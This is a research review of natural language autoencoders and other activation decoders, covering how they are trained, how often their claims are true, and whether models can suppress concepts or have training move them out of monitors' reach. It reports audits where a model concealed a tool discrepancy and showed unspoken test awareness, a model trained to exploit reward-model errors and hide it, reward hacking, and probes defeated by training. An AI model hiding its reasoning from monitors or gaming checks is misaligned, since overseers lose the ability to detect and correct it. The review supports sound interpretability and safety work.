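Developers train activation oracles on questions with known answers, so the training covers only what developers already know how to check. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need known answers. Their reward depends only on how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the verbalizer's description, so developers can train them on any text, but NLAs can also score well when most of their claims are false.

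### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, and another researcher independently arrived at nearly the same design. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector in four or five short passages, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens. The activation usually comes from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the subject model, but it enters the verbalizer before the first layer, where word vectors normally enter. In open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore scale it to well above the length of a typical word vector. They suspect that this lets it pass through the early layers nearly intact, but they have not studied the mechanism closely.

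The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Its only input is the description, and a final learned step converts the reconstructor's own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Let h be an activation rescaled to length 1, z a description of it, and AR(z) the vector that the reconstructor builds from z. The error is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

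L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this with the error of a system that ignores the description and always answers with the mean activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If always guessing the mean activation gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. Both errors are averages over many activations, so the FVE doesn't show how well the NLA reconstructs any particular one.

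### Claude's guesses, then reinforcement learning

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Training begins with a warm start on the guesses described earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagines a language model's thoughts at the end of a text. The verbalizer learns to produce the guess from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Claude sees only the text, not the activation, so its guesses are in effect summaries with some predictions about what comes next. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

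The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each description into a vector. The closer the vector is to the original activation, the higher the reward for that description, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to write similar ones. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

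The reward does not require readable English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their FVE kept rising. The warm start now prevents this, together with a penalty on the verbalizer for moving too far from how it wrote just after the warm start. The language of an NLA description therefore comes from Claude's guesses.

### Use in audits before release

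Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. Across five such transcripts, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned any other. The auditors suspected that the cause was training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such data when they looked for it.

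In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out the answer in advance and used it. A separate method, which traces the SAE features that contribute to an output, supported this account of the arithmetic. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The auditors concluded from this NLA evidence alone that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

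The auditors also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Only 4% of ordinary coding transcripts counted as aware. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Steering the model towards suspicion raised the rate, and steering it away lowered it. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

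Šekrst and Geld accept that some state inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object that a state that only detected artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way, so these experiments do not confirm that the model *believed* it was in a test.

In an evaluation that tested whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the NLA's descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own text did. Sampling explains part of this gap, since the 50 sampled tokens were a small share of a response of several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens right beside a written suspicion did not mention it. The activations may have lacked the suspicion, or the verbalizer may have left it out. In either case, an auditor who had only those descriptions would not have learned of it, so the absence of a suspicion from NLA descriptions is weak evidence that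 the model has none.

### How often the claims are true

To measure accuracy, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out and judge the checkable claims in its descriptions. About 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% about details such as quotations. The wrong claims were usually close to the subject. For one text about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

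The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning while the FVE rose. The descriptions did become more informative on five tests of whether a reader could learn known facts from them, such as a user's occupation. Scores improved for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on one test for Opus 4.6). However, Denamganaï cites an analysis of open models in which reinforcement learning raised the FVE but the descriptions' success at revealing behaviours implanted in the model fell or fluctuated.

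Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes and trusting a specific claim more when it recurs at several tokens. They found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. Theme may be enough for some audits, since an auditor who learns that a model's activations encode information about its grader can investigate the details herself. But repetition only helps against errors that vary from token to token. A verbalizer that had learned the wrong name for something would repeat that name at every token where the thing appeared.

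All of the judged claims were about the input text. Nobody knows how often an NLA is wrong about a model's plans or reasons.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score could not have ensured accuracy. They imagine a description whose first clause is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and whose second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second characterizes the activation by giving its purpose. If someone replaced the second clause with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector. A false clause that left the vector unchanged would score as well as the true one.

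Scoring by reconstruction differs from testing by intervention, which checks an explanation against the model's behaviour, however the explanation is worded. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and identified an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about the feature, the model would probably have given some other answer.

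The reward also gives the verbalizer little reason to mention a small harmful component. If a concealed aim accounts for 1% of the variance in a model's activations, leaving it out of the description would lower FVE by at most about 0.01, and the verbalizer might gain more by using the space to quote the last few words of the text. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a researcher added a small length penalty to the reward, and the descriptions became 28% shorter with no drop in FVE. Terser wording explains some of this, but part of a normal description probably does nothing for reconstruction, and the reward does not depend on whether that part is true.

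Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the score favours true claims. They deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results varied too much for the reconstructor to serve as a reliable check on individual claims. Šekrst and Geld take the ordering as a sign that the score rewards closeness and that true claims are just the closest on average. The data fit a milder reading equally well, which is that related false claims help because they are partly true. A claim that names the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, still correctly conveys that the text is about Korean history. More convincingly, Šekrst and Geld point out that every deleted claim was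 about the input, so the experiment did not test any claim about purpose.

Their two kinds of clause are also harder to separate than their example suggests. If a model represents the aim of misleading its grader, then the words "mislead the grader" help to identify that activation and should raise the score. An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows that words about purpose can matter. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They took the NLA's description at one token of those instructions, changed "reward" to "penalty", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that this evidence came from the steering, not the score, because a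 wrong word that led to the same vector would have scored just as high.

### An NLA that learned from false descriptions

Two researchers tested a version of this argument by training NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code and changing only Claude's guesses. With normal guesses, the FVE reached 0.70.

In the simplest variant, every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer added this sentence to all its descriptions, but it disappeared within the first 100 of 780 reinforcement learning steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information about the activation, so the verbalizer scored better by using those tokens for something else.

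The researchers then had Claude express a love of Carthage through the wording of its guesses, which should have been harder to remove. Carthage still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. At the end there were two mentions in 1,000 descriptions, and neither was admiring.

For the last variant, Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on a Latin American textile art, it claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. The researchers trained one NLA on such guesses and compared it with the normal one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new texts. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text:

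| Claude's guesses | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed nearly all the gap in FVE, but 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were still implausible. It also made the normal NLA less accurate than it was after the warm start. Denamganaï, who cites these results, notes that the researchers did not address whether a language model is a valid judge of plausibility. An unreliable judge could shift the percentages, but it would be unlikely to create a tenfold difference between two NLAs judged the same way.

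The researchers offer two explanations for how false descriptions can support such good reconstruction. One is that a small amount of accurate information helps a lot. Claude nearly always quoted the final words of the text correctly, even when it invented the rest. In a side experiment, the researchers kept only the last paragraph of each normal guess, which describes the final token, and the resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that the false claims vary systematically with the text, and the reconstructor learns which falsehood goes with which kind of activation.

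These experiments suggest that whoever supplies the warm-start data can have a lasting but limited influence on the descriptions. Training removes a slogan because it wastes space, but does not remove a false statement that changes with the activation, because the reconstructor can use it. If a verbalizer had learned a harmless name for something harmful, it would presumably keep the name, and the penalty for changing its style would help preserve it. Nobody has tested this with a single concept.

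The experiments used one small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic used for its NLA for the same model. Even the normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so a larger NLA might resist false guesses better. But ranking the three NLAs by FVE would have put the most accurate one, for Opus 4.6, last, with an FVE of 0.61.

### True accounts against close rivals

Denamganaï explains the gap between reconstruction and truth by comparing two games. In the training game, the verbalizer describes an activation and the reconstructor tries to reproduce it from the description. The description never has to rule anything out. In the second game, an auditor needs to use the description to work out which of several possible explanations of the model's behavior is true. A description that is ideal for the first game can be useless for the second.

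Testing this with human auditors would have taken too long, so Denamganaï used the reconstructor as the judge. It turned each candidate account into a vector, and the account whose vector pointed most nearly in the direction of the real activation won. The test used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations between users and chatbots, with one activation from near the end of each. The verbalizer's own description served as the true account, and it faced three kinds of competitor:

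- Some were descriptions of other conversations.
- Rival accounts were copies of the true account in which another language model had changed one, two or four claims. At least 96% of the wording stayed the same, and a further model confirmed that the meaning had changed.
- Mechanical edits replaced words without aiming to make any claim false.

| Competitor | Comparisons the true account won |
|---|---|
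| Descriptions of other conversations | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Rivals with one changed claim | 60.2% |
| Mechanical edits of one word | 48% to 51% |

The figure for one-claim rivals comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%. Guessing would win half of the comparisons, so the judge may have done no better than chance. Rivals with two or four changed claims were not clearly easier to reject. All of these results come from one checkpoint, a single trained version of one NLA.

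The judge could match a description to its activation even when the description contained a false claim. It picked the right activation out of 40 for 95% of the original descriptions and for the same share of the rivals. The NLA's independent inventor had earlier matched 95.7% of descriptions to the right activation among 1,000, and took this as a sign that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good.

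The judge did so poorly because changing one claim in a description barely changes the reconstruction error. The reconstructor's estimate already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word, such as "trademark" to "copyright", moves the estimate by about 1.6 degrees, almost exactly at right angles to that error. Similarly, someone who stands 22 metres from a post and steps 1.6 metres sideways ends up only about 6 centimetres further from it. A rival description with one claim changed increased the error by only 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a description of another conversation increased it by almost 24.

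The false claim raises the squared distance that training minimizes by roughly half a percent, while a description of the wrong conversation roughly quadruples it. Training therefore barely penalizes the verbalizer for writing "copyright" where "trademark" would be correct.

Denamganaï presents the result as a best case because the judge trained alongside the verbalizer and sees the real activation, which human auditors never see. This is doubtful as a prediction about human auditors. The true account in the test is the description itself, so anyone who had read it would immediately choose it over an altered copy, and would be right as often as the description is.

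That last condition is also a problem for the test, which assumes that the verbalizer's original claims are true. In the experiments with Claude's guesses, a normally trained NLA for the same model made mostly false claims. If the original claim was also false in half of the comparisons here, and the judge chose at random in those, then 60.2% overall would correspond to about 70% in the comparisons that had a right answer. If nearly all of the original claims were false, the score would be very weak evidence about truth. The finding that the reconstructor barely reacts to a change in one claim does not depend on this assumption.

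The rivals also differed only in facts about the conversation, which a reader could probably have checked against the transcript. Denamganaï did not test claims about what the model planned. Some evidence suggests that the reconstructor's outputs contain more information than this judge used. A small classifier trained on them separated true descriptions from lightly corrupted ones 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the original scoring method. It is unknown whether the classifier would also reject rivals.

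### Whether the two halves share a private code

A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together could develop a private code, in which an adjective, for example, might stand for something unrelated to its usual meaning. The reconstruction would be excellent, but a human reader would not realize that she was missing information.

If the code lies in the choice of words, rewriting a description without changing its meaning should destroy the code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow as training went on. Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One cut each description to a few sentences, so a drop was inevitable. The other made the description coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. The researchers reasonably point out that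 this also removes information. But at least one of two contradictory claims must be false, so some false statements were probably helping the reconstructor.

Denamganaï expected to find a private code in the descriptions but did not find one. A separate model rewrote descriptions of 60 conversations, and the typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the description of a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2%, so the reconstructor depends more on word order than on the exact choice of words. However, 5% of the rewrites moved it more than a quarter of the way, and reading the rewrites did not reveal which ones. The rewriting model also shared its pretraining with the NLA, so the two may use language in similar ways.

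These results are reassuring about today's NLAs, but less so about one trained for longer or under a reward that favors hiding information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough optimization would probably lead to coded descriptions eventually. The garbled text in their early runs shows that the reward permits this, and writing quality declined steadily during training even with the safeguards in place.

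An average FVE could also hide a rare code. Suppose a coded phrase mattered for one activation in 1,000, and paraphrasing it reduced the FVE for that activation from 0.7 to zero. The overall FVE would drop by 0.0007, too little to notice. A tester looking for such a code would have to paraphrase the descriptions of the harmful cases and score those separately.

Rewriting a description also can't reveal a code carried by its meaning. The NLA that learned from false guesses made its false claims in ordinary English. A good translator would preserve those claims, and the reconstructor would probably still use them, so this NLA would likely pass the test.

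### The case for using NLAs anyway

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to generate hypotheses and check these by other means, as they did with the Russian replies. They do not claim that a good reconstruction proves a description true, so a description that is wrong in its details can still be worth reading if it leads to a correct hypothesis. An NLA's descriptions can also include things that nobody thought to ask about. An auditor puzzled by a reply in Russian would have had little reason to ask an oracle which native language the model attributed to the user.

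Their best evidence comes from an audit with a known answer. The subject was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit errors in reward models and conceal it. An automated auditor that could talk to the model and read NLA descriptions found the root cause without any access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, though, so it had absorbed the underlying documents itself and may have drawn on its own knowledge of them. (Test cases of this kind need controls, which a later section discusses.)

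They also suggest that a verbalizer may report honestly even when the subject model would lie, because it is rewarded for encoding the activation as fully as possible. This is plausible for content that makes up a large part of the activation, but less so for a small component, which the verbalizer can omit with almost no loss of reward.

According to Šekrst and Geld, the weakness of this defence is that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden aims, which the tool was built to find. They ask developers to list claims about purpose separately from the rest of a description, publish the error rate for claims that can be checked, and test a sample of the claims about purpose by intervention. The reconstructor makes such tests fairly easy. An auditor can edit one claim, reconstruct a vector from each version of the description, and compare the two. If the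 vectors barely differ, the score never supported the claim. If they do differ, she can add the difference to the subject model's activation and see whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already done this with a rhyme. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, Opus 4.6 ended its couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The steering worked only about half the time, so a failed test is hard to interpret. Also, if a fooled decoder produces a harmless description, an auditor can edit and test every claim in it, but not a claim that the verbalizer left out.

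## When the subject model changes its own activations

Every decoder depends on the subject model for its input. If the model weakens a concept in its activations, or training moves the concept to a place the decoder doesn't read, an auditor can get a harmless description from an unchanged decoder. A prompt might ask the model to change its activations, ordinary fine-tuning might change them by accident, or training might reward activations that look harmless. Researchers have tested such prompts on all the main kinds of decoder that produce words, but most evidence about the effects of training comes from probes.

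### Thinking about bread on request

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, asked 25 open models, with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters, to copy neutral sentences such as "The library closed early because of the heavy snowfall." In each trial, they told the model to think about a concept, such as bread, while it wrote (engage), told it not to think about the concept (suppress), or did not mention the concept (baseline). They used 50 sentences and ten concepts, and counted a trial only if the model copied the sentence almost exactly, so the output was nearly the same in all three conditions.

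To locate a concept, the researchers took the model's activation for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same request about 99 unrelated words. This gave a direction, and they measured how far each activation in the copied sentence extended along it. The effect of an instruction on one concept is

d′ = (m_instruction − m_baseline) / s_baseline

where m is the average over the 50 sentences and s_baseline is the standard deviation of the baseline values.

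The engage instruction strengthened the concept's representation in every model, with d′ between 0.7 and 16.1 at the most responsive layer. Telling a model not to think about a concept, such as bread, had much less effect. In 24 of the 25 models, the representation fell less than 0.6 standard deviations below its baseline level, measured when the model had not been asked about the concept, and in some it was slightly above baseline.

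When asked to think about a concept at intensities from 1 to 4, most models also got the order right. Kowalski and colleagues point out that such a model could in principle keep a signal just below a monitor's threshold. No model could confine the concept to a particular layer, and control was strongest in the later half of the network. An auditor might therefore benefit from reading earlier layers as well.

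Larger models did not have more control over their activations. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest overall score, two GPT-OSS models had the lowest, and newer models in a family tended to score below older ones. But control increased during the training of two Olmo models, whose scores (from 0 to 1) rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training aimed to increase control.

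### Four monitors and one suppressed concept

Kowalski and colleagues then checked whether four kinds of monitor could detect the concept. The monitors were linear probes, activation oracles, an NLA and the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. They received only the activations from the copied sentence, not those from the instruction.

| Monitor | Subject models | Engage | Suppress |
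|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, set to 1% false alarms | 9 | Detected in nearly all trials, except in the two newest architectures | Detected in 5% to 21% of trials |
| Jacobian lens, ten highest-ranked words | 13 | Listed in 76% to 99% of trials in nine models | Listed in under 10% of trials in eleven models |
| Activation oracle, asked whether the model is thinking about the concept | A smaller set | Confidence above baseline | Confidence at or near baseline |
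| NLA | Gemma 3 27B | Mentioned in 32% of trials | Mentioned in 0 of 500 trials |

The word "bread" appears in both the engage and the suppress prompts, so text inversion alone should have produced about the same number of mentions in both conditions. The difference must come from how the model processed the sentence.

The NLA result gives little reason to think that a model can hide a concept from the decoder. The NLA omitted the concept in 68% of trials even when the model had been told to think about it, so a missing mention was already weak evidence that the concept was absent. More importantly, the omissions under suppression may have been correct. Copying a sentence about snowfall requires no knowledge of bread, and the measured activations contained little more of the concept than at baseline, so an accurate description of them could leave bread out.

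Suppression did leave a trace, since the probes flagged 5% to 21% of suppression trials, compared with 1% of baseline trials. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, activations pointed more towards the concept under suppression than at baseline, but they also had smaller norms, and the two changes partly cancelled out. Activation oracles and NLAs usually rescale their inputs, so the smaller norms should not have hidden the trace. It was probably too weak to show up in their outputs.

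The experiment therefore shows that models can keep a concept out of their activations when the task doesn't require it. An auditor needs to know whether a model can hide a concept while still using it. A model that is misleading its grader presumably has to represent something about the grader, and suppressing that representation might also stop the deception. To test this, researchers would need a task that depends on the suppressed concept.

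Kowalski and colleagues tried a harder task, in which Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials while instructed to think about an unrelated concept. The model's accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest. At most levels of difficulty, the instruction still strengthened the concept in its activations without making the answers worse. A model can evidently represent an irrelevant concept while it works, but the question remains open because the experiment did not test whether it could suppress a concept it needed.

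Kowalski and colleagues also acknowledge that an ordinary transcript monitor would immediately catch an open instruction to hide a thought, which makes the method a poor choice for someone who controls only the input. A transcript monitor would not help if a model suppressed a concept without being asked, but the experiment does not show a model doing this. The concepts tested were also concrete and harmless, and the researchers think that something like deception may be spread more widely through the activations and so be harder to control. However, they did not search for better prompts or train the models, so their results may understate what models can do.

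### Control with feedback

A model might be better at changing its activations if it gets feedback. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, told models to raise or lower a score computed from their own activations and showed them the score after every turn. When the models could choose their sentences, one moved its score by 24 points on a scale of about 100. But the sentences it wrote for other models moved their scores by similar amounts. This suggests it had at least partly learned which sentences scored well, which it could do without access to its own activations.

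The researchers then kept the sentence constant, so only the model's processing could change. Seven of the ten models showed no control. In the other three, the gap between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it was at most 1.8 points after 30 turns. One of the three was Qwen 3.6 27B, which had the third-lowest control score in Kowalski and colleagues' study, so the two tests may measure different abilities.

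The most relevant test used sentences that a safety monitor would flag, such as a false statement for a truthfulness monitor. Across six monitors, none of the eight models learned to lower the scores as instructed, though one managed to raise them by about a point. Telling the models what the monitor detected and suggesting a strategy made them slightly worse at the task.

The monitors' scores also drifted by tens of points over a conversation, whether the feedback was real or random. Prolonging a conversation changed the scores far more than any deliberate effort did. Baldelli and colleagues did not test models above 32 billion parameters and do not rule out that larger models have better control.

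### Fine-tuning that moves a concept by accident

Updating a model can also unintentionally make its activations harder to read. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models, then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

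Compressing the models' weights lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning caused a drop of that size in 43% to 54% of cases, although none of it targeted the probes. Probes for personal information had drops this large most often (57% of all updates), and probes for unsafe requests least often (8%).

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still present but encoded in a different direction. In a further test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged cases by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which required no labelled examples.

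Duan tested only probes, and a decoder that writes English may cope better because it isn't restricted to one direction. For example, the base oracles described earlier often named the secret word in models fine-tuned to play Taboo. But if a decoder does misread an updated model, it may write a fluent description of something else, with no obvious sign to the auditor that the update caused the error. She should therefore repeat her tests on known cases after each round of fine-tuning. Training a new decoder on the updated model is riskier because an oracle trained this way can develop a blind spot for what she is looking for, as Bersia and Gaintseva found.

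### When training rewards a clean reading

Unlike accidental changes, training that penalizes harmful readings tends to make a harmful model look harmless, because it rewards any change that makes the reading look less harmful, whether or not the harmful behaviour stops. Earlier work cited by Baldelli and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to hide harmless concepts from some monitors also evaded monitors they had not encountered in training.

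Only small, informal tests have applied similar pressure to decoders that write English. In a preliminary stress test of an NLA, the share of wrong readings rose from 26.5% to 81.4%, while 99.6% of the subject model's answers stayed the same. The test covered one small model, one NLA and one narrow kind of question. It did not involve training the subject model, so it shows that an NLA's descriptions can become wrong while the model's answers stay the same, but not that a training run would cause this.

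In a small replication of the work on concept-hiding models, activation oracles lost less accuracy than linear probes on a 9-billion-parameter model but more on a 27-billion-parameter one. The researcher used only 900 training examples and a few simple concepts. For some concepts, the oracle raised false alarms more than a quarter of the time. Neither test is enough to predict how a decoder would fare against a large training run.

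### How the pressure builds over time

The most detailed evidence about training again comes from probes. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained models to avoid unwanted concepts and tracked what happened to the probes that measured those concepts. Suppose a model writes a text τ with probability π(τ), and a probe gives the activation z for that text a score g(z), which is high when the concept is present. In simplified form, the gradient of the average score is

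average of [g(z) · ∇log π(τ)] + average of [∇g(z)]

Training moves against this gradient. The first term makes the model less likely to write texts with high scores. The second changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower score. A developer who uses the score only as a reward keeps the first term and drops the second.

In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to solve arithmetic puzzles without opening a file that contained the target number. Ordinary reinforcement learning soon led it to open the file every time. A penalty based on a probe for forbidden actions almost eliminated this, with or without the second term. The two versions had very different effects on the probe, though, and a similar experiment on harmful answers from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern:

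| Concept | Second term included | Training updates | Original probe | Newly trained linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | No | 150 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Opening the file | Yes | 150 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | Yes | 50 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful answers (Mistral only) | Yes | 400 | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |

(The figures are balanced accuracy for the file, where guessing scores 0.5, and AUC for harmful answers.)

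The last row is the most worrying for an auditor. After 400 updates, the original probe tended to rank harmful answers as safer than harmless ones, so relying on it would have been worse than having no probe. The information was still in the activations, though, because a new linear probe worked nearly as well as the original had before training.

Dropping the second term protected the probe but did not make longer training safe. When Fel and colleagues kept training with a score from a frozen copy of the model, the answers eventually became long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless. The model had learned to exploit the score through its text instead of its activations.

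Their theoretical analysis explains why a concept can come back after training has removed it from one direction. In a simple two-layer network, the researchers blocked the direction that represented an unwanted concept and let training continue. The concept reappeared in another direction, at an initial speed of roughly

‖Pw‖ · β

where β measures how much the concept helps with the task, and ‖Pw‖ measures how strongly the output depends on the directions that remain open. A useful concept therefore returns faster than a useless one. This is bad news for auditing, since the harmful strategies that training reinforces are the ones that earn reward.

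A developer could respond by repeatedly finding the concept and blocking it again. The researchers tried this in a slightly larger network. When they waited 20 training steps or more between updates to the block, the concept kept returning in a form that a linear probe could read. When they updated the block every ten steps or fewer, a linear probe recovered almost none of the concept, but a nonlinear probe recovered 99% of its variation, and the network still used it.

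The concept was now encoded in the relationship between other quantities. For example, two numbers in an activation might rise and fall together when a concept is present but move in opposite directions when it is absent. If each number has the same average in both cases, a linear probe can't distinguish them, but a probe that uses how the two numbers vary together can.

This result comes from a single run of a very small network. In the experiment on harmful answers, nonlinear probes improved on new linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, and by a similar amount in models trained without the penalty. So there is little sign yet that language models hide concepts in this way. Fel and colleagues did not test any decoder that writes English. Such a decoder can in principle recognise nonlinear patterns, but it may never have encountered the concept in that form in training.

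### Whether to keep the decoder out of training

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in 2025 that developers should never train a model using the tools that reveal how it works. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes his reasoning that developers use these tools to discover misbehaviour, and that training on them teaches a model to defeat them. On this view, a decoder stays informative only as long as developers don't use it to train the model.

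Suppose half of all training runs produce a model with a harmful aim, and a decoder detects the aim in 80% of those models with no false alarms. A model with a clean reading then has a one-in-six chance of having the aim. The chance is still one in six if the developer discards every flagged model and starts again until one passes. But if she trains a flagged model until its reading is clean, that figure may no longer hold, because the training may have removed the aim or only stopped the decoder from detecting it. The reading is the same in both cases, so she needs other evidence to tell which happened.

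Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues against a ban on such research. All training optimizes an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on a model's outputs but forbid training on its internals. Some goals may be easier to specify using internals, such as whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew it was being watched. He also thinks it is unclear whether interpretability tools are reliable enough to serve as a final check on a trained model, which is the use the ban is meant to protect.

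Nanda expects the risk to depend on the method. Gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution, so a penalty may work well if the model has another good way to do its task. Goodfire, the company where Fel and colleagues work, similarly advises against training a model to resist what it learns from the data. Nanda worries more about methods that regularly retrain the probe, because they could eventually produce a model that probes cannot read. Fel and colleagues used this kind of method when they retrained their small network every few steps.

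One critic replies that when bad behaviour disappears after training on internals, the obvious possibility is that the internals have become obscured. The critic also expects developers to adopt any useful method unless someone proves that it obscures the internals, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answers that interpretability is not a single technique and that activation oracles might still work after probes fail. He says he doesn't know whether they would, and the small replication does little to settle the question.

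Fel and colleagues also oppose a blanket ban. They argue that the failures they found follow predictable patterns and that a suitable new probe can detect each one. Their company has an interest in this conclusion, but their results include the strongest evidence against trusting an old probe after training. They also point out that developers already apply indirect pressure when they change rewards or settings in response to observed bad behaviour. A developer who keeps adjusting a training run until the NLA's descriptions look harmless is using the NLA in training, even if no gradient passes through it.

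Kowalski and colleagues recommend that developers never train models against activation monitors, because this could hide a model's control over its activations instead of removing it. A less strict policy would allow training against a probe but not against the decoder. The decoder would then be a better check than the probe, but not a fully independent one, since models trained to evade one monitor can also evade others. An auditor would need to test the decoder on the trained model, using content she knows is in the activations, before relying on it.

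## Test cases with known answers, and the controls they need

To find out whether something has fooled a decoder, a tester must know the right answer and must have seen the decoder give it before applying any adversarial pressure. Suppose a decoder names a model's secret word at one position in five. If someone then retrains the model and the decoder misses the word at some position, the retraining probably didn't cause the miss, since the decoder was already missing the word at four positions in five. The test can only use positions where the decoder was right before the retraining. Even there, the decoder may have guessed the word or inferred it from the surrounding text rather than reading it from the activation.

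### Which truths a test can check

In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot about the dose of a painkiller. We can tell from the transcript that she asked about a painkiller, but not whether the model represents her as a nurse. We might be able to tell that from the activation. But one activation isn't enough to tell whether the model states the dose *because* it represents her as a nurse, since that depends on the whole computation and later layers may not use that representation.

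Most accuracy figures for decoders cover claims about the text because these are easy to check. To check a claim about the activation, a tester needs evidence from outside the decoder, such as a new probe.

Testing claims about the computation requires an intervention. Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful when the role it gives to a state is the role that state plays in producing the output. In the painkiller case, a tester could alter the guess about the user encoded in the activation and see whether the answer changes. She could also alter the input. If a model reliably answers A to a plain question and B when the user hints at B, then the hint caused the change, even if the model's reasoning never mentions it. This test doesn't establish the motive, so a description that said the model wanted to please the user would remain unchecked.

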